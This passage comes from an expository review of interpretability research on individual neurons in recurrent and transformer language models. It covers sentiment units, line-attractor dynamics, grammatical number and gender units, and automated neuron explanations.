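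If almost all the sentiment information were in one unit, a classifier without that unit should fail. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, using the released weights and four datasets: the Stanford sentences, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, short customer reviews from Amazon, and the long IMDB reviews. They trained classifiers on 70 per cent of each dataset, tuned them on 10 per cent and tested them on the remaining 20. One classifier used every unit, one all but the sentiment neuron, and one only the sentiment neuron.

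| Accuracy (%) | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron removed | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On the Stanford sentences, the model classified about two more of the roughly 2,000 test sentences correctly without the unit, which is too few to show that the unit does harm.

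The last column helps explain why Radford and colleagues thought the sentiment neuron held nearly all the model's information about sentiment. On IMDB, the neuron alone does almost as well as the other 4,095 units combined. But the last two rows show that those other units also hold nearly all of this information, so neither adds much to the other. On single sentences the neuron captures less of it, and a classifier that uses the neuron alone makes about 40 per cent more errors on the Stanford set than one that uses all the units.

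Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 more classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 units chosen at random. The sentiment neuron alone scored in the lower tail of their distribution. The comparison is uneven because each of these classifiers had 100 inputs instead of one, but it shows that sentiment information is widely spread through the state.

The hundred weak units from the earlier example show how this can happen. Each averages +0.1 after a favourable review and −0.1 after an unfavourable one. If each also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of two-thirds, a single unit identifies the sentiment correctly only 56 per cent of the time. The sum of all hundred is right 93 per cent of the time, because the signals add up to 10 while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 6.7.

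Yet those units need not have much influence on what the model writes. Suppose the model's log-odds of continuing with praise are 4u + 0.04V, where u is the strong unit and V is the sum of the weak ones. After an unfavourable review, u is −1 and V is about −10, so the log-odds are −4.4 and the chance of praise is 1 per cent. Forcing u to +1 raises that chance to 97 per cent, although every weak unit still indicates a bad review. Setting u to zero instead gives 40 per cent. A researcher who trains a new classifier without u can choose the best weights for the weak units, so the classifier loses little accuracy. The model's own output weights are already fixed, and in this example they give u most of the influence.

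A unit can therefore predict sentiment well and strongly affect the model's output even if a classifier does just as well without it. A classifier could also need a unit that has little effect on the output, if the model puts its large weights on other units. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs but left it working inside the language model. The gates of every other cell depend on the whole hidden vector, so some of the sentiment information in the other units may have come from the sentiment neuron. Their result rules out the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that unit to predict text.

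In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) study the same three questions separately in two small transformers: whether sentiment information is present, what effect changing it has, and whether it helps a classifier.

Other training runs have also produced a sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, as in an earlier reproduction by NVIDIA. Either sign can arise because negating the cell's new values, along with every weight that reads from it, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Anyone who wants to steer a retrained copy therefore has to find the unit and its sign again. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA (2018) cut the training time from a month to under four hours with 128 processors. That run scored 90.1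 per cent on the Stanford sentences and 90.4 on IMDB, but these figures are for the full representation, and the paper doesn't analyse the single unit.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

Sentiment information is spread over many units, so describing the whole state may explain more than describing one cell. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe the whole state in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, to classify reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford set. Unlike OpenAI's model, these networks read whole words and learned from sentiment labels.

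The method uses the network's update rule, hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where h is the hidden state and x is the current word. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change when there is no input, so h = F(h, 0). The researchers searched for states that very nearly satisfied this equation and found about 500 for each network. These points lay along a nearly straight curve, which pointed in the direction that the network's output layer used to decide between favourable and unfavourable.

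A state near such a line quickly settles onto it and stays there, which makes the line an attractor. Positive words push the state one way along the line, negative words push it the other way, and neutral words hardly move it, so its position is a running total of the evidence. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words.

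The count lasts longer when displacements of the state fade more slowly. Near a fixed point, the state's movement separates into patterns of activity, each of which shrinks by its own factor λ per word. A word read k words before the end keeps λᵏ of its original effect on that pattern. The time constant, 1/|ln λ|, is the number of words it takes for the effect to fall to 37 per cent. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest pattern ran along the line and had a time constant of about 1,000 words, while the next two had time constants of about 100. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so a word at the start of an average review keeps about 84 per cent of its effect on the slowest pattern and 17 per cent on the next two.

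The linear description predicted each next state with an error of about 10 per cent, and the errors built up over a review. It also treats "not bad" as two separate words. A follow-up paper, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020), found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push a GRU's state off the line, which changes the effect of the next words. After "not", positive words count for less or become negative. The state drifts back to the line within five to ten words.

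Later researchers extended the account to other tasks. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), a network that sorts text into three categories accumulates evidence on a triangle. For N categories, the shape has N − 1 dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same fixed-point search to networks that classify what a user is asking for.

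A line attractor would appear as a sentiment neuron only if the line ran mostly along one unit's axis. Radford and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates might encourage this, because the gates act on each cell separately. But the LSTMs trained on labels have the same kind of gates, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the individual units in those networks as inscrutable at a glance. They did not analyse OpenAI's model, so it is an open question whether its sentiment neuron lies on a line attractor. In transformers, researchers usually look for a sentiment direction, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one direction is enough.

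### A last sentence that reverses the estimate

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that their GRU gave more weight to words near the start and end of a review, whereas a pure count would weight all words equally. Each positive or negative word first moved the output by a large amount, and the effect then shrank over about 50 words to a smaller permanent value. The review ended before the effects of the last words could shrink this far. Opening words counted for more because the GRU's learned starting state amplified them, as the word "extremely" would.

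Here is an invented review of a restaurant:

*Good soup. Friendly staff. We loved the garden. The place next door is awful.*

Suppose "good", "friendly" and "loved" each count +1 and "awful" counts −2. Each of these words adds its value to a lasting sum, and twice its value to a second quantity that shrinks by 10 per cent with every further word. The running estimate is the two added together. These numbers are invented too. For simplicity, the lasting sum doesn't decay and the starting state has no special effect.

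| Text read so far | Lasting sum | Fading part | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good soup. | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Friendly staff. | 2 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| We loved the garden. | 3 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| The place next door is | 3 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| awful. | 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 50 neutral words | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The review is favourable throughout, and its last sentence is about a different restaurant. But the estimate turns negative at the final word, and a classifier that reads the state there would label the review unfavourable. Another fifty neutral words would make the estimate positive again. Moving the last sentence to the beginning gives a final estimate of +3.0.

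Chada found the opposite problem in a real review, which criticised one restaurant but ended by praising another. The sentiment neuron's value reflected the praise, not the criticism.

On ordinary reviews, the extra weight on the ending does little harm and may help slightly. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to each review to let the fading part die away, test accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points, or about 20 reviews. A text written to exploit the extra weight can do much more harm.

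### One word at the end of a review

Radford and colleagues had suspected that their model focused on the last few sentences of long documents. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding one word, "Wonderful" or "Terrible", to the end of every test example and rerunning the classifiers. They also tried adding ten sentiment words to the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long as the others. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that use all the units in the final state.

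| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered | Positive ending | Negative ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, one word | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, one word | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 |
| Amazon, one word | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 |
| IMDB, one word | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, ten words | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |

Half of the IMDB reviews are favourable, so labelling every review favourable would score 50 per cent. With ten positive words added to the end of each review, the classifier scored 50.30 per cent, so the added words determined almost every classification. A single word had nearly the same effect on the Stanford sentences but little effect on full-length reviews.

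Donnelly and Roegiest also tried to fix this weakness by giving the classifier the average of each cell's value over the whole text instead of the final state. For the invented restaurant review, the average estimate is +5.1 even though the last value is −1.0. Averaging made the real classifiers far more robust. With ten positive words at the end, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.82 to 89.73 per cent. But averaging lowered accuracy on short texts, such as the unaltered Stanford sentences, where it was 88.03 per cent. Combining the average with the final state restored that accuracy but brought back most of the weakness, and one positive word reduced the Stanford score to 53.93 per cent.

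These endings are targeted inputs for a classifier that reads the final state, and they push its errors in a predictable direction. Whether the full text justifies the new label is partly a matter of judgement, since a final "Terrible" does add some criticism to a one-sentence review. The experiment counts the original label as correct in every case. This is easiest to defend for the IMDB reviews, because ten words of praise at the end of a long, detailed complaint would be unlikely to persuade a person that the review is positive.

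The evidence about the sentiment neuron itself is less direct, because the classifiers in this test used all 4,096 units and Donnelly and Roegiest don't report how much the added words changed unit 2388's activation. The activation very probably changed in the expected direction, given how sharply the unit responds to strong words elsewhere, but the misclassifications may also have depended on other units.

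There appears to be no published test of whether such an ending changes the text that the language model writes. Donnelly and Roegiest generated no text, and Radford and colleagues controlled the text they generated by overwriting the unit. The closest evidence comes from the runs in which Adelani and colleagues did not alter the unit, so that only the input review could influence the sentiment of the output. In those runs, 63 to 71 per cent of the new reviews matched the sentiment of the original. However, the originals were genuine reviews, whose sentiment the model would be expected to continue, and the study didn't record the unit's value.

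The effect on generated text could be smaller than the effect on the classifier, because a sudden change in the unit's value might fade within a few dozen words, as it does in the GRU. It could also be larger, because a model generating text takes its own output as input. If adding "Terrible" to the end of a favourable review made the next sentence a complaint, that complaint would lower the unit's value further and make another complaint more likely. OpenAI released the weights, so a researcher could measure this by sampling continuations with and without the added word, then sampling again with the word added but unit 2388 reset to its earlier value.

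## Grammatical number units in recurrent models

Whether a verb should be singular or plural is less open to dispute than how favourable a review is, so an experimenter can write thousands of test sentences with known answers and change one noun at a time. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used such sentences in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* to find out how an LSTM retains the number of a subject until it reaches the verb. They studied a model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units each.

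One type of test sentence is "The boy near the cars greets the guy". After the model has read "The boy near the cars", the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to "greets" and "greet", and counts the answer as correct if "greets" is more probable. The subject, "boy", is four words before the verb, and the plural noun "cars" is directly before it, so a model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would choose "greet". Linguists call a noun like "cars" an attractor, and people also make more agreement errors when one is present.

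Each combination of singular and plural nouns had 600 sentences. With a singular subject, the model chose the correct verb form 99.2 per cent of the time when the second noun was also singular ("car"), but only 87.2 per cent when it was plural ("cars"). Accuracy was lower still, at 68.9 per cent, when a person's name followed a plural subject, as in "The boys near Pat greet the guy".

### Removing every unit in turn

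Researchers found the line-length cells and the sentiment neuron because each correlated with a property of the text. Lakretz and colleagues instead ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing it at zero while the model ran and measuring the model's accuracy on the agreement tasks. This method finds units that the model's predictions depend on, whereas the disputed ablation of the sentiment neuron removed it only from a classifier's inputs.

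Only two units consistently brought accuracy down to around chance (50 per cent) in the harder sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 points.

| Sentence type | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
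| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. The model needs neither unit for sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", where the subject and verb are adjacent.

The last row of the table shows that which units the search finds depends on the test sentences. Removing the singular unit made little difference on sentences from real text, so a search using only those sentences would have missed it.

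A search that removes one unit at a time can also miss groups of units that do the same job. Sajjad and colleagues note that testing every combination is computationally infeasible. 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million sets of three.

Lakretz and colleagues found one such group by other means. They trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988. It worked for a few words after the subject, but its predictions reversed around the attractor. They then identified ten "short-range units" that store the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten did.

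Researchers can check a candidate group of units with little compute by ablating it. In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) first measured how sensitive each unit in an LSTM classifier was to each label. Dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping the units specialised for a label predictably reduced accuracy on that label.

### How the number reaches the verb

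The LSTM's gates allow a single cell to carry the subject's number past another noun. In "The boy near the cars greets", an idealised singular unit would work as follows:

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes (f = 0) and clears the old value. The input gate opens (i = 1), and the new value g = −1 sets the cell to −1. After a plural subject the input gate would stay shut, leaving the cell at 0.
2. At "near", "the" and "cars", the forget gate is open (f = 1) and the input gate is shut (i = 0). The cell stays at −1, and the number of "cars" cannot enter it.
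3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens (o = 1), and the hidden value becomes tanh(−1), or −0.76. The unit has negative weights to singular verb forms and positive weights to plural ones, so its negative value makes "greets" more likely.

To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose the weights are −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet", so that the unit adds about 3.0 to the log-odds of "greets". If the short-range units, which now store the number of "cars", subtract 1 from the log-odds, the model gives "greets" a probability of 89 per cent, counting only these two words. Setting the singular unit to zero lowers the probability to 27 per cent.

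The recorded gates and cell values of both number units follow this scheme, except that the input gate is only partly closed on the word immediately after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. English also allows an unrelated noun in that position, as in "The boy cars frighten runs away". This noun might overwrite the stored number, but none of their agreement tasks contains such a sentence.

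The gates also need a signal for when to hold the number and when to replace it. To find its source, the researchers trained a linear model to predict, from all the units, how many grammatical phrases were open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", that count is 3 at "cousins", 6 at "teachers" and 2 at "are". They chose sentences in which the count did not simply rise with word position. The predictions explained 85 per cent of the variance in the count, and a small set of units had unusually large weights. Removing these units together lowered accuracy in most of the tasks with an attractor.

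The activation of one of these units, number 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply afterwards. This happens even when another verb comes between them. Compared with other connections into the number units, unit 1150 has exceptionally positive weights to their forget gates and exceptionally negative weights to their input gates. While its activation is positive, it therefore keeps the forget gates open and the input gates shut, as step 2 requires. When its activation turns negative after the verb, the number units can take a new value.

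The wiring and the ablations together make a stronger case than either alone. The study doesn't report overwriting a number unit with the opposite value to see whether the verb changes. However, the idealised singular unit is at zero after a plural subject, so fixing it at zero gives it a value it would normally have in a different sentence.

When the model chose the wrong verb after an attractor, the number units almost always still held the right number. The researchers observed this informally and suggest that the short-range units may have caused the errors. If so, changing "car" to "cars" changes the output while the singular unit still holds the right number. Whether "cars" counts as a targeted input for the short-range units depends on what they represent. The attractor gives them a wrong value if they represent the subject's number, but if they represent the last noun's number, their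 value is right and the model uses it at the wrong time.

### Italian number and French gender

In *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search on an Italian LSTM of the same size, and on 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In the original Italian network, unit 815 encodes both numbers, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular. Removing it reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects with a singular attractor, but only from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects with a plural one.

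Removing a single unit never reduced any Italian network's accuracy to chance, so the researchers ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top few together. For plural subjects, average accuracy reached chance after two removals and fell to around 10 per cent after more, with the networks choosing the singular verb almost every time. The networks apparently default to the singular and use dedicated units mainly to signal a plural.

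A similar imbalance appears in French. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia and removed each unit in turn. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" (the dress with the bag is blue), the adjective must be feminine to match "robe", although the masculine "sac" is closer. They report one to five critical units in each network. Removing them cut performance by over 40 per cent in some constructions where a noun of the other gender came between the two words that had to agree. The same units mattered for adjectives and past participles, which suggests that they track gender as a general category.

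Removing these units disrupted feminine agreement far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues say this supports an earlier proposal that LSTMs build default values, such as masculine, into their weights and store the other values explicitly. Transformers may do something similar. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that plural features changed the verb more effectively than singular ones. A default also makes errors easier to predict, because a network that loses the stored value should tend towards the singular or the masculine.

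### Two subjects at once

Lakretz and colleagues predicted that, with so few long-range units, the model would fail on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". The model must store the plural number of "keys" until "are" and, in the meantime, the singular number of "man" until "holds". If the long-range units already hold the number of "keys", they have no room for the number of "man". The short-range units cannot keep it either, because the number of "cabinets" replaces it.

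The prediction requires that both subjects come before either verb and that another noun separate the inner subject from its verb. The researchers varied these two conditions separately, which gave four sentence types, and tested the Italian network on 4,096 sentences of each type. The table gives English translations of the examples and describes results on the italicised verb when the two subjects differ in number.

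| Example | Prediction | Model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy says that the woman *knows* the dog | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| The boy says that the woman next to the son *knows* the dog | good | almost no errors | few errors |
| The boy who the daughter *loves* knows the farmer | none | many errors, but better than chance | more errors |
| The boy who the daughter near the woman *loves* knows the farmer | poor | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

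In the last type, the model chose the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time. This is worse than guessing, so the error was systematic. The model tended to give the inner verb the number of the outer subject. Recordings of unit 815 fit this explanation. The unit kept the outer subject's number until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and its verb had the other number. In the first two types, it returned to baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number.

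The model did better than chance on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject than the inner verb is. If distance alone caused the errors, the outer verb would have been harder than the inner one. The main results also control for the noun nearest the inner verb by keeping it plural in every sentence, so the extra errors when the two subjects differ in number must come from the outer subject.

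The networks may also do poorly because such sentences are rare in the training text. Lakretz and colleagues reply that people rarely encounter them either and still do better. They also cite LSTMs trained on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting, which failed on deeper levels. This doesn't rule out rarity, because training does little to teach a network to hold two numbers at once if the text seldom requires it, so rarity may help explain the limit.

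Every sentence in this experiment is ordinary grammatical text, with no stray punctuation or extreme length. Someone who knew only how the number units work could have written sentences that make the model fail and predicted which verb it would get wrong. But the failure doesn't quite fit the definition of an exploit, because unit 815 correctly stores the outer subject's number throughout. The model goes wrong by using that number for the inner verb. Similarly, the overlong line in the toy countdown example led to a bad prediction even though the count was accurate. To confirm that the unit causes the errors, a researcher could overwrite its value with the inner subject's number just before the inner verb and check whether the model then predicts the correct verb form.

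For comparison, 61 Italian-speaking students read similar sentences one word at a time, two per second, and reported violations. An error meant missing a verb with the wrong number, so their task differed somewhat from the model's task of predicting the verb. When the two subjects differed in number, the students, like the model, made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Separating the inner subject from its verb did not significantly increase the students' errors, though it greatly increased the model's.

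The students did only slightly better than chance on the hardest verbs (p = 0.028). The researchers therefore allow that LSTMs and people may differ only in degree, with LSTMs failing at two long dependencies and people at three.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) ran an English version of the test on the same English LSTM and on four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. The transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb when it directly followed its subject. Putting three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", pushed the transformers below chance in one condition, with a singular inner subject between two plural nouns. The LSTM fell below chance in that condition and in its reverse, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns.

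The GPT-2 result is weak evidence about current models, but it complicates the explanation based on scarce units. A transformer doesn't have to carry the grammatical number of "man" in one cell, yet these transformers failed on the same verb. Either they had a comparable bottleneck somewhere else, or such sentences are hard for a reason unrelated to how many units a model has. Researchers correctly predicted the LSTM's failure from its units, but they can't infer that a model has such units just because it fails in the same way.

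## Single neurons in transformers

A transformer can attend to the subject when it reaches the verb, so its interpretable neurons may have different functions from the LSTM's number units. Researchers have looked for them mainly in the hidden layers of the MLP blocks. Some of the neurons they found are as easy to describe as the quote cell of 2015, but these are a small share of the total. Many others that look just as clear on one set of texts respond to unrelated things in other texts.

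### Probes that may use only a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven models of the Pythia family, a set of open transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French, being Python code or containing a particular compound word. For each property they trained sparse probes, classifiers that use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the best neuron, and raising k shows how much the others add. Having so few inputs also leaves a probe little room to memorise, which was the weakness Antverg and Belinkov had found in a common type of probe.

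Precision and recall helped to show what a neuron was tracking. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the property, and recall is the share of cases with the property that the probe flags. One neuron in the largest model was active at every passive verb, so its recall was high. It was also active on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles, so its precision was low, and "passive verb" is too narrow a name for it.

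The clearest single neurons responded to the kind of text in the input. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in French, in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages with the same keyword. In the smallest model, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the same experiment raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest may use more neurons to process French.

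Even these neurons don't match their features exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons are inactive in comments. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a combined precision and recall score above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. Headings are so rare in a random sample of text that they barely affected the score.

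Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compounds such as "social security", which a model reads as two tokens but which means something that neither word means alone. In the early layers, they found many neurons that picked out one compound almost perfectly in the probe's data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model is active on "prime factors", but across ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 highest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

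The compound can still be identified from several such neurons together. Three neurons in one layer are active on "social security", but each is also active on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those other phrases mostly differ between neurons, so adding the three activations separates "social security" from nearly everything else in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

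### Neurons that recur across training runs

A second search, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), did not start from a list of properties. The researchers reasoned that a neuron is more likely to represent something if it reappears when training starts from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different starting weights. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

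With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the best correlation this produced from the original one. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) passed, compared with 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small. These figures are close to Karpathy's guess that 5 per cent of his LSTM cells had an interpretable role, but they measure how many neurons reappear across training runs, and a neuron found in only one run could still be interpretable.

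Most of the universal neurons have clear interpretations. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to plurals, to negation, to places in Canada, or to a comma in the previous token. Position neurons are the most similar to the countdown cell of 2015, but their activation depends on the distance from the start of the whole text, so a newline doesn't reset them.

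*Universal Neurons* also sorts neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set, and partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary while lowering the rest. Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. A neuron that suppresses years is nevertheless active far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that it is active whenever a year is plausible, and that many such neurons, some raising the probability of a year and others lowering it, give a better-calibrated estimate than a single neuron would.

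A few neurons have subtler effects. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large weights but barely changes any token's score directly. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed it at higher values, the final normalisation step shrank all the scores together. The ranking of the tokens stayed mostly the same, but the model became less certain. Another neuron effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend mostly to the first token of the text, where it has little to copy.

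A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training in five models. They appeared early, over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly raised the loss. That is good evidence that the models use them as a group, but it doesn't establish that each one does what its description suggests.

### From a full stop to a capital letter

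One kind of neuron in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is simple enough to follow from input to output. It is active on punctuation that ends a sentence. Suppose the model has just read "The shop was closed." At the full stop, the residual stream matches the neuron's key, so its activation a is high, and it adds a times its value vector v to the stream. If uₜ is the part of the final matrix that produces the score of token t, the neuron's direct effect on that score is

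change in score of t = a · (v · uₜ)

Suppose a is 3 and v · uₜ is 0.5 for "However" and −0.4 for "however". The neuron then raises the score of "However" by 1.5 and lowers the score of "however" by 1.2, which adds 2.7 to the log-odds of the capitalised form. Counting only these two tokens, if "However" had a 60 per cent chance without the neuron, it has a 96 per cent chance with it. The calculation leaves out the final normalisation and anything that later layers do in response.

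Gurnee and colleagues computed v · uₜ for the real neurons across the whole vocabulary. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones. Among capitalised tokens, "Finally" and "However" gained most, while chemical symbols, proper nouns and words with capitals in the middle lost most. The neurons therefore promote words that open a sentence more than capitals in general. The lower-case tokens that gained most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which often follow a full stop in a web address. Someone who looked only at the inputs might call these end-of-sentence neurons and miss their role in web addresses.

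This input is available at the current token, but other neurons depend on attention heads to bring in information from earlier words. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), Neo, Cohen and Barez studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights closely match a single token. One of them raises the probability of "as". After "will be available as early", an attention head adds a vector matching the neuron's input weights to the residual stream. This raises the neuron's activation and makes "as" more likely. The same head contributes little before the "as" in "such as" or "so long as", so in those phrases the neuron must get its input from another source.

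Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each attention head activates its neuron, then tested whether the description predicted the head's activity on new prompts. Some heads have a clear description, but the average score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, only slightly above the 0.5 or so expected from guessing.

### One neuron, several readings

Researchers had already found problems with naming a neuron after the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values.

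The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were historical statements that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Any one of these sets alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron they examined across the four collections.

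The neurons were no more meaningful to annotators than random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators in a pair found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that came from a neuron, 82 per cent of those that came from a random direction, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random.

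Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, similar sentences lie close together within a region, and people readily see patterns. Any direction will therefore have a cluster of similar sentences at its far end, and a different cluster in each collection. Some directions did have a consistent meaning across all four collections. For about 1.6 per cent of pairings between a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in every collection as the neuron's value rose. This would almost never happen by chance.

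The result tells us less about MLP neurons than its wording suggests, because the 768 numbers are channels of the final layer's output, which need not mean anything individually. The compound-word neurons are better evidence because they are MLP neurons, and their meaning also changes from one body of text to another.

### Explanations written by a language model

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label neurons in bulk by using GPT-4 to write the descriptions (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 receives a sequence of tokens with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then tries to predict the activations from that description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

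OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of its GPT-2 model. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, according to the company's announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, so a low score may mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron badly, that the neuron is hard to interpret, or both.

About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, scored 0.8 or higher. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these on new sentences written for each neuron. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the text that fitted their explanations, and 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted the explanation. These neurons are among the best-scoring in the model, though the test counts any activation above zero.

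The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to "2000" but not "2001". The explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong, but it would probably get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in five random excerpts.

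They then tested whether the model uses the neurons as explained. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model that can do the task predicts 2024. If one neuron represents the year in the prompt, replacing its value with the value it takes for a different year should change the answer to the year after that one. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way for the concepts in the neurons' explanations.

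Superposition would produce both the shifting labels and the low scores. Suppose a neuron takes a value of 3 for questions about songs, 2.5 for sentences that open with a date and 2 for objects pulled from pockets. On a question site, the ten sentences that activate it most will all be about songs. In an encyclopedia with no such questions, all ten will open with dates. Each label correctly describes only part of what the neuron responds to.

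If a neuron responds equally to m unrelated, equally rare features, an explanation that names only one of them correlates with the neuron's activation at about 1/√m, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.25 for sixteen. The actual explanation scores came partly from excerpts with high activations, so they may not follow this formula, but they should fall similarly as m grows.

### Circuits made of neurons

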